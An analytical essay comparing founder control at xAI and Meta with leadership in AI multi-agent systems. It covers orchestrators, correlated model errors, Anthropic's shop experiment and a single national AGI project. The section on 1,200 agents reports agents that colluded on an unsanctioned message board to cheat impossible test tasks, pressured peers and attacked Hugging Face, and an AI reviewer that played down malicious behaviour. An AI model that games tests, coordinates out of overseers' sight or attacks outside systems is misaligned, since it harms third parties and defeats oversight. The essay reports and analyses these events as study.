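Both founders could make very large bets, but not all of them required founder control. Microsoft and Amazon have also spent enormous sums on data centres, and their chief executives have no super-voting shares. Meta's spending on the metaverse is a better example of what founder control allows, because a board that answered to ordinary shareholders would probably have cut it in 2022. At xAI, the best examples are the pace of construction and the merger with SpaceX.

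Musk and Zuckerberg both acted quickly once they accepted that something had failed. Musk had an option on Cursor about a month after saying that xAI needed rebuilding, and Zuckerberg replaced the leadership of Meta's AI work within three months of Llama 4's release. It is harder to tell how long they took to notice the problems. Co-founders had been leaving xAI since 2024, but nobody outside the company knows what they told Musk or when.

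Llama 4's weaknesses were obvious within days because developers could test it against other models. The metaverse had no comparable test, and Zuckerberg had always said it would take many years, so poor results in any one year did not prove him wrong. A founder who can't be removed may be most likely to persist with a mistake when only he can declare the project a failure.

Neither company has had to manage without its founder. Gwynne Shotwell has run SpaceX's daily operations for many years, so the rocket business might cope well if Musk left. The rebuilt xAI looks more dependent on him, since most of its co-founders left and he had their replacements report to him. Both founders have shown they can buy a new team when the old one fails or leaves, but that wouldn't help either company if the founder himself left.

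### For and against founders who cannot be removed

The best argument for founder control is that some valuable projects look like failures for years. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, and its first three rockets failed before one reached orbit in 2008. Shareholders with the power to dismiss him might have done so after the third failure. SpaceX, citing NASA, puts the historical average cost of launching a kilogram at $18,500 and the cost on its first Falcon 9, in 2010, at about $2,700.

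Founder control can also make it easier to cancel a bad plan. Musk could say publicly that xAI "was not built right" and start again. A hired chief executive who said the same of his company would give the board a reason to dismiss him, so he might defend the plan long after he had stopped believing in it.

Conventional checks do not always work either. In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, Whitehead worries about these companies' structures but concedes that most banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. Meta's directors say that, according to "various studies", unequal voting rights do not hinder a company's performance.

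Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), however, argue in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* that even investors who think Musk is the best person to run SpaceX should want limits on him. He may be the best at increasing the company's value and still take too much of it for himself. SpaceX's charter explicitly allows him to take business opportunities offered to the company. He is also free to spend his time elsewhere, as he did while running Tesla, when he bought Twitter and later worked for the government.

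They also object that an excellent leader at 54, Musk's age when they wrote, may be a poor one at 74 or 84. If Musk dies or becomes incapable, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the people managing his trusts, whom SpaceX has not named. Their remaining objection is that he could sell most of his shares and keep control, so other people would bear most of the losses from his mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel write that he could sell any fraction, which is a slight overstatement because he has to keep more Class B shares than everyone else combined.

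A time limit on unequal voting rights would answer some of these objections while still protecting a young company. *Pre-declaration* (2026), by the pension investor Railpen, says research shows that any early advantages of unequal voting rights fade rapidly. The fund that proposed equal votes at Meta suggested phasing them out over seven years. If Meta had adopted a seven-year limit when it listed its shares in 2012, Zuckerberg would have lost his voting majority in 2019, before he bet on the metaverse or released Llama. Whether shareholders would have been better off depends on whether they would have allowed his AI investments but blocked those in virtual worlds.

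Founder control also affects people who are not shareholders. Shareholders knew the terms and can sell, but people harmed by a dangerous model would have had no such choice. According to Pearl's account of the meeting with Cursor's staff, Musk said that AI would become too advanced for humanity to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. That conclusion is very risky, and nobody at SpaceX has the votes to overrule him if it is wrong.

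### Is it the structure or the man?

Musk and Zuckerberg have both had control throughout, so neither case shows what he would have done without it. Founder control alone can't explain the differences between their companies, because both have it. Meta has a hugely profitable advertising business and Musk runs several companies at once, and either fact could matter more than the founders' voting rights. The similarities between the two companies may be typical of AI companies, many of which have reorganised repeatedly and spent heavily in these years.

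Musk has no super-voting shares at Tesla, but its directors still let him spend months on other work, which suggests that some of his power comes from his reputation and from investors' fear of losing him. Jensen Huang, who also had no voting control at Nvidia, resigned and was back within eleven days. But Nvidia's directors could accept his resignation and refuse for a while to take him back, whereas SpaceX's directors would have needed Musk's consent to do the same.

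The finding that powerful chief executives bring more variable results came from hundreds of firms, so xAI and Meta add almost no evidence to it. A better test would follow many companies before and after their founders lost their extra votes. Time limits on those votes would create such cases, but Meta and SpaceX could adopt them only with their founders' votes.

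## Agent systems run by one orchestrating model

Researchers can test the effect of leadership more directly in groups of AI agents than in companies. AI agents are AI models that act through tools, such as a web browser, over many steps. Researchers can't rerun xAI's history without Musk in control, but they can give the same models the same task several times and change only which agent directs the others.

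### What an orchestrator does

Suppose a user asks whether a company can afford a merger. The orchestrator works out what the answer has to cover. It splits the work into parts, such as the company's official filings, news about regulators and the likely effects on operations, and writes instructions for a worker agent on each part. The workers search, calculate and report back. The orchestrator then checks their reports for gaps and contradictions. If it finds any, it revises the plan and sends new instructions. Otherwise it combines the reports into an answer. It stops when the answer seems complete or when it reaches a limit the developers have set.

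Workers usually see only their own part of the task, so only the orchestrator sees the whole. It also decides which worker does what, which reports to accept and when to finish. Few human leaders are this central, because their subordinates know what the organisation is trying to do and can act without instructions.

Developers can also organise agents without an orchestrator. In one design, each agent attempts the task independently, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a peer-to-peer debate, agents read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds until they agree or vote. Mixed designs keep the orchestrator but let the workers message each other. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also describes a hierarchy with several layers of managers and a shared pool of messages that any agent can read or add to.

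A single agent working alone is the most centralised design, even though it directs no other agents, because one model makes every decision and sees all the information. It is also the fairest comparison for an orchestrator, since a team that does no better than one agent only adds expense.

### The same tasks under five designs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent, debating, orchestrated and mixed. The study used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The expanded 2026 version covers six sets of tasks and 260 combinations of model, design and task set.

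Teams normally had three workers. An orchestrator could run up to five rounds of instructions and reports, while debaters had three rounds. Every design had the same tools and task prompts.

Kim and colleagues say they also gave every design the same computing budget, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models process). But their settings allow a lone agent 10 steps, while an orchestrator's three workers can take up to 45 between them (three steps each in each of five rounds). The teams may therefore have had more computation in practice. If so, the extra computation could explain some of their successes, and it would make their failures more striking.

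The table shows a single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, and how much two of the team designs changed it. The changes are relative to the single agent's rate, so on financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, the orchestrated teams succeeded 63.1% of the time.

| Task set | Lone agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with an orchestrator |
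|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

An orchestrator did best only on financial analysis, where debate came close with a gain of 74.5%. Debate did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The fall on command-line tasks from 34.4% to 27.8% could be chance, because Kim and colleagues gave each combination only 20 of those tasks.

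The records of individual attempts help explain the difference between finance and planning. In finance, one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news, and neither has to wait for the other. A lone agent has to do these jobs one at a time and tends to run out of steps before it has looked at enough sources.

In the planning tasks, an agent has to make an object in Minecraft. A lone agent could look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object in three steps. An orchestrator instead assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs were unnecessary. The messages about them used up the budget.

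In Alonso and colleagues' model of a company with two divisions, a greater need for coordination strengthens the case for a headquarters. Here, the task whose steps depended most on each other went best when a single model did all of it. The results differ because a company has to divide its work, since no manager can know everything, whereas a single model could hold all the information these planning tasks required. When several agents share a task, each has to compress its information into messages, and some of it is lost.

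Coordination also takes time. An orchestrated team needed 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a lone agent and 44.3 for a mixed team. The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, and the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted gives about 157 turns for a team of ten. They tested teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models, and orchestrated teams of the stronger model gained little beyond five agents.

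### How far the results extend

Kim and colleagues' main rule is that extra agents rarely help once a lone agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 model and task-set pairs in software and command-line work. But debate between agents improved on a lone agent that already completed 62.9% of the office tasks, and an orchestrator worsened results on command-line tasks, where the lone agent was well below the threshold.

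The statistical support for the rule is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The model term that directly tests the rule has a p-value of 0.004, meaning that a pattern this strong would rarely arise by chance. But the p-value rises to 0.105 when the calculation accounts for results from the same task set being related. The conclusion cites a lower p-value from a different term, which shows only that tasks that suit a lone agent tend to suit teams too.

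The same predictive model picked the best design for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back to test it. It did less well when they tried three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research. It predicted that the mixed design would be best for all three, but that design was best for none. An orchestrator raised their success rates from 45% to 48%, from 36% to 44% and from 34% to 48%, respectively, which were much larger gains than it had given the older models on the same tasks. Companies have since released far stronger models, so the lasting lesson is probably that the best design depends on whether the work divides cleanly.

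### Two meanings of "error amplification"

The paper also reports how much each design amplifies errors, using two measures that are easy to confuse. The task-level measure compares how often a team and a lone agent fail:

task-level amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − lone agent's success rate)

A value above 1 means the team fails more often. For orchestrated teams, the value is 0.57 on financial analysis and 1.66 on Minecraft planning. Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3, but their average success rates imply slightly lower values, about 1.0 for orchestrated teams and 1.2 for independent agents.

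The trace-level measure comes from the execution trace, the log of everything the agents wrote and did. It estimates the extra work caused by mistakes spreading between agents or by failures of coordination. A lone agent scores 1.0 by definition, orchestrated teams 4.4, mixed teams 5.1, debating teams 7.8 and independent agents 17.2.

A lone agent already fails on more than half of the tasks, so the figure of 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. The figure is also hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures among independent agents, which never communicate, yet these agents score worst on a measure that is supposed to reflect such failures. The trace-level score also did not by itself predict success once their statistical model accounted for other features of the designs.

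The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because a direct count of mistakes broadly supports it. Agents working under an orchestrator had an 8.3% rate of forgetting or ignoring facts they had already established, compared with 24.1% for agents working independently. The rate of self-contradiction was 9.1% under an orchestrator and 16.8% for independent agents. Sah and Stiglitz's screening model would predict this, since a second reviewer who can reject work stops more bad work.

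But an orchestrated team completed about as many tasks as a lone agent on average, 46.3% against 46.6%. Much of the orchestrator's checking therefore seems to have fixed problems caused by dividing the work.

### A checker that cannot check itself

In 2024 Huang and co-authors found that hierarchical teams of agents were the most resilient to a faulty worker. That fits the later results, because an agent above the workers can notice a bad report before it reaches anyone else.

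*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a hypothetical case in which an error goes unchecked. A forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent trusts the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the materials the company needs, and agents further down the chain plan around the same figure. An orchestrator that compared the forecast with last year's sales would probably catch the mistake.

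According to the same report, an orchestrator's own mistakes spread much more easily. If it divides a task badly or picks the wrong specialists, the error affects every worker downstream. The workers generally can't see the full task, so they can't check whether their instructions fit it.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a task has five parts and five workers do one part each. Each worker gets its part wrong 10% of the time, and the answer is right only if all five parts are right. Assume also that:

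- the workers err independently of each other
- the orchestrator notices 80% of wrong reports and never rejects a right one
- a worker whose report comes back tries once more, with the same 10% chance of error and no further check.

Without checking, all five parts are right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. With checking, a part ends up wrong only if the worker errs and then either the orchestrator misses the error or the second attempt also fails. The chance of that is 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2.8%, so the whole answer is right 0.972⁵ = 87% of the time, which cuts failures by about two-thirds.

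Suppose the user asks about a company's debts in 2025 and the orchestrator writes "2024" in all five sets of instructions. The workers are as good as before and the orchestrator checks them just as carefully, but the answer is wrong every time. The checks miss the error because the orchestrator compares each report with its own mistaken instructions. It sends back 0.4 reports per task on average, the same as when its instructions are correct.

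If the orchestrator misreads one task in ten, overall success falls from 87% to 78%. That is still much better than the 59% without checking, which assumes someone else divides the task correctly. The orchestrator would have to misread nearly a third of all tasks before the team would do better without it. The example therefore supports using an orchestrator, but the orchestrator's misreadings cause 46% of the remaining failures, even though it errs no more often than any one worker.

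### Do most failures start at the top?

In real systems, the orchestrator may be at fault even more often than that. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined failures in four orchestrated systems, built for writing research reports, coding, browsing the web and answering questions from retrieved documents. GPT-4o was the orchestrator in all four, and the workers ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. People read the records of failed tasks and blamed either the orchestrator, for planning badly or choosing the wrong workers, or a worker, for misusing its tools.

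On average, 67.7% of the failures were attributed to the orchestrator. Its share was highest, at 79%, in the system that answered questions from documents, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. It was lowest, at about 64%, in the web browsing system, because workers there ran into broken image links and unexpected page content. Orchestrators also lost track of a task's progress, and then repeated steps or stopped too early.

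These shares do not show that the orchestrator errs more often than a worker. In the five-worker example, it would cause 67.7% of failures if it misread about 22% of tasks. But a real orchestrator also makes many more kinds of decision than a worker, and each is another chance to fail.

Blame is also hard to assign. If a worker sends back a wrong figure and the orchestrator accepts it, both have failed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an orchestrator can absorb workers' mistakes, which adds to its load and partly explains why it looks worse than the workers do. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on teams of agents, points out that a small error can spread through several rounds, making it hard to trace where it began. The same team may also succeed on one attempt at a request and fail on the next attempt at the same request, as Yan and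 colleagues note, so a single failure may reveal little about the design.

### Changing the model in charge

A better way to measure the orchestrator's importance is to change only that model. Zhu and colleagues tested about 25 models as orchestrators, each directing the same seven workers. They built 679 tasks backwards from known answers so that they could check each step as well as the result. The system completed 44.1% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as orchestrator but only 7.4% with DeepSeek-R1.

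Replacing an orchestrator is much easier than replacing Jensen Huang. A developer changes one setting, and the new model can read the complete record of what the user asked and what the workers reported. The workers won't quit over the change. But the wide range of results shows that a team can still depend heavily on which model is in charge.

Models that reason at length before acting often performed poorly as orchestrators. GPT-5 completed 11.7% of tasks, while the older GPT-4.1 completed 29.6%. When Zhu and colleagues reduced GPT-5's reasoning, it used 69% fewer tokens, and the share of steps it got right rose from 25% to 30%. They think that a model's own reasoning distracts it from the instructions and reports it receives. In Aghion and Tirole's model of organisations, an overloaded leader leaves real authority to her subordinates, but an overloaded orchestrator can't do that if its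 workers wait for instructions and haven't been given a description of the task.

A smaller test by Kim and colleagues suggests the orchestrator is less important. They combined a strong and a weak model from the same company on web research, and tried each as the orchestrator with the other working under it.

| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong models throughout |
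|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

Weak workers lowered success slightly more than a weak orchestrator did in all three cases, although each gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. In the GPT-5 and Gemini teams, a weak model in either position lowered success by at least 13 percentage points. Web research depends heavily on workers finding the right page, so the orchestrator may matter less there than in tasks that need a long plan.

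Neither experiment exactly reverses the study of faulty workers, because a weak orchestrator may do everything a little worse, whereas a faulty one might do most tasks well and badly misread a few. A direct test would insert a known misreading into the instructions of an otherwise capable orchestrator, then record whether any worker objected and whether the team recovered.

### What the entropy measure can detect

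Zhu and colleagues also tried to measure how an orchestrator loses control as a task goes on. At each step they recorded how likely it was to choose each worker next, and calculated the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the orchestrator chooses worker i. H is 0 when the orchestrator is certain to choose one particular worker, 1 when the probability is split equally between two workers, and about 2.8, its maximum, when all seven are equally likely. Entropy therefore measures how uncertain the orchestrator's next assignment is.

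The proposed formula for the orchestrator's uncertainty over time has two main parts. The first is a wave that dies away as the orchestrator tries different approaches and settles on one. The second is a rise proportional to ln(t + 1) at step t, as the record of earlier reports grows longer and harder to use. On this account, an orchestrator collapses when the growing record makes it more uncertain than it can handle.

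Some models' accuracy did fall sharply. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 92% of first steps right but only 22% of second steps. Workers' reports also contributed to the uncertainty. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the workers' outputs with clean, correct evidence, the size of the initial wave fell from 3.16 to 0.49, and when they added misleading signals, it rose to 9.85. This is another reason not to attribute the 67.7% to the orchestrator alone.

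The formula is less convincing. It has six adjustable numbers, and the main analysis fits it to only six steps, so a close match would be likely even if the theory were wrong. It also can't describe a long task. With the values fitted to DeepSeek-V3.1, the steady rise alone would add about 4.2 by step 20, more than the maximum possible with seven workers.

Low entropy also does not guarantee a good plan. An orchestrator that has misread "2025" as "2024" may select a worker to look up the 2024 accounts with near certainty. Its entropy would then be close to zero even though the whole team was working on the wrong question.

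### Catching a misread task

Some newer systems do more than repeat a failed step. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes an orchestrator that monitors the work, detects and diagnoses failures, chooses a remedy and checks that it worked. In the main test it completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for a system that only tried again and 93.8% for one that made a whole new plan. When each system was allowed one recovery attempt, the orchestrator completed 94.0%, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for replanning, so its advantage came from the diagnosis rather than extra attempts.

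This approach depends on errors being visible. A broken tool produces an error message, but *OrchestraBench* (2026) warns that a task sent to the wrong agent can still produce a plausible response. It adds that tests which record only final success can't show which decision failed or how far the error spread, and proposes to measure both.

A simpler safeguard is to show every worker the user's original request along with the orchestrator's instructions. Suppose each worker in the earlier example has a 30% chance of detecting a mismatch between the two, and the orchestrator corrects its error whenever any worker flags one. The chance that all five miss the error is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If the orchestrator misreads one task in ten, fewer than 2% of tasks would then go ahead on a misreading, and overall success would recover from 78% to 85%.

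That calculation assumes the orchestrator listens, which Cesar Chavez did not do when his colleagues objected. It also assumes the five workers read the request independently. If they are copies of the same model as the orchestrator, they may all misread it in the same way.

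## Groups of agents that are copies of one model

One model can also determine how a system behaves when no agent has decision rights over the others. Developers often run many copies of a model at once. Every copy has the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, so the copies share the same tendencies and blind spots. On many questions they will all decide the same way, much as if one leader had decided for them. The more often they make the same mistakes, the less able they are to check each other.

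### How often models make the same mistake

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Two good models agree on most answers because both are right, so the study took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

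When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so guessing among them would produce agreement a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when different companies had built them to different designs.

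Some of this agreement arises because almost every model is prone to choosing certain wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often the other models pick the same wrong answer to that question. This comparison helps explain the errors, but shared errors make a vote less accurate whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

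### What another copy adds

The variance formula for correlated errors needs r, the correlation between errors over all questions. The 60% figure can't be used for r because it measures agreement only when both models are wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured r on five sets of maths and science questions. The average was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of different sizes from one family, and 0.47 between models from different companies.

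The table uses n/[1 + (n − 1)r] to convert these correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges.

| Who answers | r | Two answers | Seven answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| Models from one family | 0.52 | 1.32 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Models from different companies | 0.47 | 1.36 | 1.83 | 2.13 |

Six extra copies therefore add about as much as 0.4 of an independent judge, and any number of further copies would add less than another 0.1 in total.

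The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to votes, but Liu's voting tests mostly agree with it. On 30 hard competition problems, one model stopped improving after about eight attempts per problem, and the majority answer from 32 attempts was right 43% of the time. Four models from different companies, with one attempt each, reached 70%. Part of that gap may be because some of the other models were better at maths. When Liu compared panels of equal average accuracy, mixing models still raised accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on those problems, but by almost nothing on another year's competition or on a set of science questions.

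*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain why adding more copies stops helping. It divides each copy's error on a rough numerical estimate into the model's average error on that question and a random remainder. The remainders are almost uncorrelated between copies (correlations of −0.01 to 0.03), so averaging many copies' estimates removes them but leaves the average error, which every copy shares.

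Correlation also weakens the safeguard of showing every worker the user's original request. In the earlier example, five independent workers, each with a 70% chance of missing the orchestrator's misreading, all missed it 17% of the time. In Liu's model, some questions fool nearly every copy and others fool very few, so the chance that all five miss it is the product, for j = 0 to 4, of

(0.7k + j) / (k + j), where k = 1/r − 1

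With r = 0.68, this comes to 55%. The safeguard would then raise overall success from 78% to only 82%, instead of 85%.

A model is also bad at choosing among its own answers. Liu had one model produce 12 answers to each of 198 science questions, and at least one of the 12 was right on 53% of the questions. When the same model scored the answers and picked the best, its choice was right 26.3% of the time, worse than the 33.3% from taking its most common answer. A panel of different models chose correctly 35.9% of the time.

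Using several companies' models does not always help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes the three about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1. This comparison may overstate the humans' advantage, because their figures come from other research and the correlation depends partly on which events are forecast. An event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasts wrong in the same direction.

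### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic has tried putting one copy of a model in charge of another. In 2025 it let a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, partly because staff kept talking it into discounts. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a second phase, in which the company and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed the chief executive's approval.

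The shop improved, and few weeks ended in a loss. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite having Cash as its chief executive.

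As a second reviewer, Cash stopped only about one request in nine. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and Cash were both ready to sign. Another member of staff had to tell them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. The two agents also sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence", which Cash, as the supervisor, should have stopped.

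Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Anthropic changed the tools, instructions and models in the same period, and did not report trying a different model as chief executive. Anthropic also suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. Other companies train their models to be helpful too, so a manager running on another company's model might have been just as generous.

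Making Claudius follow procedures worked better. It had to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its delivery dates more realistic. A lookup gives the model new information, whereas a second copy of the model may only repeat the first one's guess.

The improved shop had also become easier to run because Anthropic's staff had grown tired of tricking it. But when reporters at The Wall Street Journal later tested the set-up in their newsroom, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the journalists staged a "boardroom coup" against Cash, according to an article by one of them that To Vima republished.

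### How 1,200 agents organised themselves

A much larger group of near-identical agents formed by accident in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills and meant each to work alone, but some found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the records at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in five days. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

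Nobody had given these agents a common goal, but many were trying to get a passing score on tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. An agent that found the board could read what others had tried, and usually began to help. Wijk and colleagues report that agents thought the group's research into cheating would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

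Sharing a model probably made this easier. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the reader and the writer were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The group could also change direction quickly. Before the attack on Hugging Face, most agents were working on other projects. Within hours of an early breakthrough, hundreds had switched to it, and over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part.

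The group later gained a leader. About ten hours after one agent started the board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters. When agents had little budget left, the recruiters pressed them to risk their own tasks for the group's benefit.

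This agent was an informal leader of the kind Freeman described, and its larger budget gave it more time for the role than most agents had. But its position was much less secure than that of Freeman's elites. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% to about 5% in two days as other coordinators took over the attack.

The agents divided the attack into "lanes" and developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. When the owner of one shared file went silent and the file disappeared, another agent announced a countdown to allow time for vetoes, then restored the file. The owner later thanked it. The rules sometimes failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead, and another found that somebody had overwritten its work after it had asked others to hold off. After one agent accidentally posted under another's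 name, at least 19 agents began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages.

None of these rules provided a check on the attack itself. The vetoes that Wijk and colleagues describe concerned who should act and when, not whether to attack Hugging Face at all. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, though at least one judged it malicious and refused to take part.

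About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Identical weights therefore can't fully explain why the agents acted together, though OpenAI trained both models. The agents were also in the same test and reading the same messages, which would lead even quite different models to act alike.

Having many agents did not prevent a basic mistake. Hundreds of them spent days, and much of the group's work, trying to get past a check that they believed was part of the scoring, but OpenAI had not included it. They had got the idea from a published paper about the test. Like Broomell and Budescu's human judges, they shared their evidence and so shared the error.

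Early on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, for unknown reasons. They included all eleven agents the investigators had identified as the main coordinators of the attack, and activity then fell sharply. The fall resembles the collapse of an armed group that has lost its leader, but it may also have had other causes, since many ordinary agents stopped too, the attack had produced little of use, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. A new coordinator was active on 13 July, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted some of its methods. A new coordinator can read the old one's notes, as a replacement orchestrator can, and if it is a copy of the same model it also has the same abilities.

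The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another agent replied that the first review might have overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues warn that their report may therefore make the agents look better coordinated than they were.

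### Can copies be made to differ?

Agents with identical weights can behave differently, because a model's response also depends on its instructions, its role and what it has read. In the Hugging Face incident, copies of one model became coordinators, recruiters and volunteers. In Anthropic's shop, a third agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom clothing and other goods, many at a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius did better than Cash partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. More forceful instructions eventually stopped some of Cash's bad habits.

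But agents can do different jobs and still make the same mistakes. Clothius took over part of Claudius's work and did not have to catch its errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested checking more directly. It gave models separate roles as proposers and auditors and compared their verdicts with a single judge's. When one small model filled every role, the team's errors were the most similar to the judge's, and the team scored only 3 points higher. A team with a larger model as proposer and the small one as auditor made errors that were the least similar to the judge's and scored 10 points higher. The study compared only six teams, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

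In that study, pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a more decisive one reduced the shared errors, but using an auditor from another company's family of models did not. A developer should therefore measure whether a checker makes different mistakes from the model it checks, rather than assume it does because another company made it. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned to combine the forecasts of 15 models gave more weight to those with unusual errors, and its weights were almost unrelated to the models' individual accuracy.

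Retraining may not produce different errors either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports on two judges trained from the same base model by the same method, differing only in their random starting point. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models in the same test.

A separate role should help most when a model has learned something but does not use it. Claude may well have learned about the ban on onion contracts. If so, a copy told to look only for legal problems could have stopped the deal. A separate role would not help if the model had never learned of the law or had learned something false about it. Catching the problem would then require a legal database, a different model or a person who knew the law.

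## One national AI project, and institutions run by one model indefinitely

When copies of one model all make the same mistake, other companies with other models can still do the work properly. Two arrangements would weaken that protection. One is a single national or allied project that merges the leading AI companies' work to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The other is an institution in which one model and its copies fill every post indefinitely.

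### Racing, security and power

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most detailed comparison of one project with several. Its publisher, Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, calls it a rough note.

Companies have a reason to skimp on safety if a rival might otherwise get ahead, and a single national project would have no Western rival. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it sounds, because teams inside one project can race each other too, and regulation might slow rival companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

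A national project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling the western companies' computing power should speed up the work, and a bigger lead would let the project slow down when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own. Suppose the United States is three years from AGI and China is four, and pooling cuts the remaining time by a quarter. The American lead grows from 12 months to 21 if only the Americans pool, but shrinks to 9 if both countries do. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and a government that had created it to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

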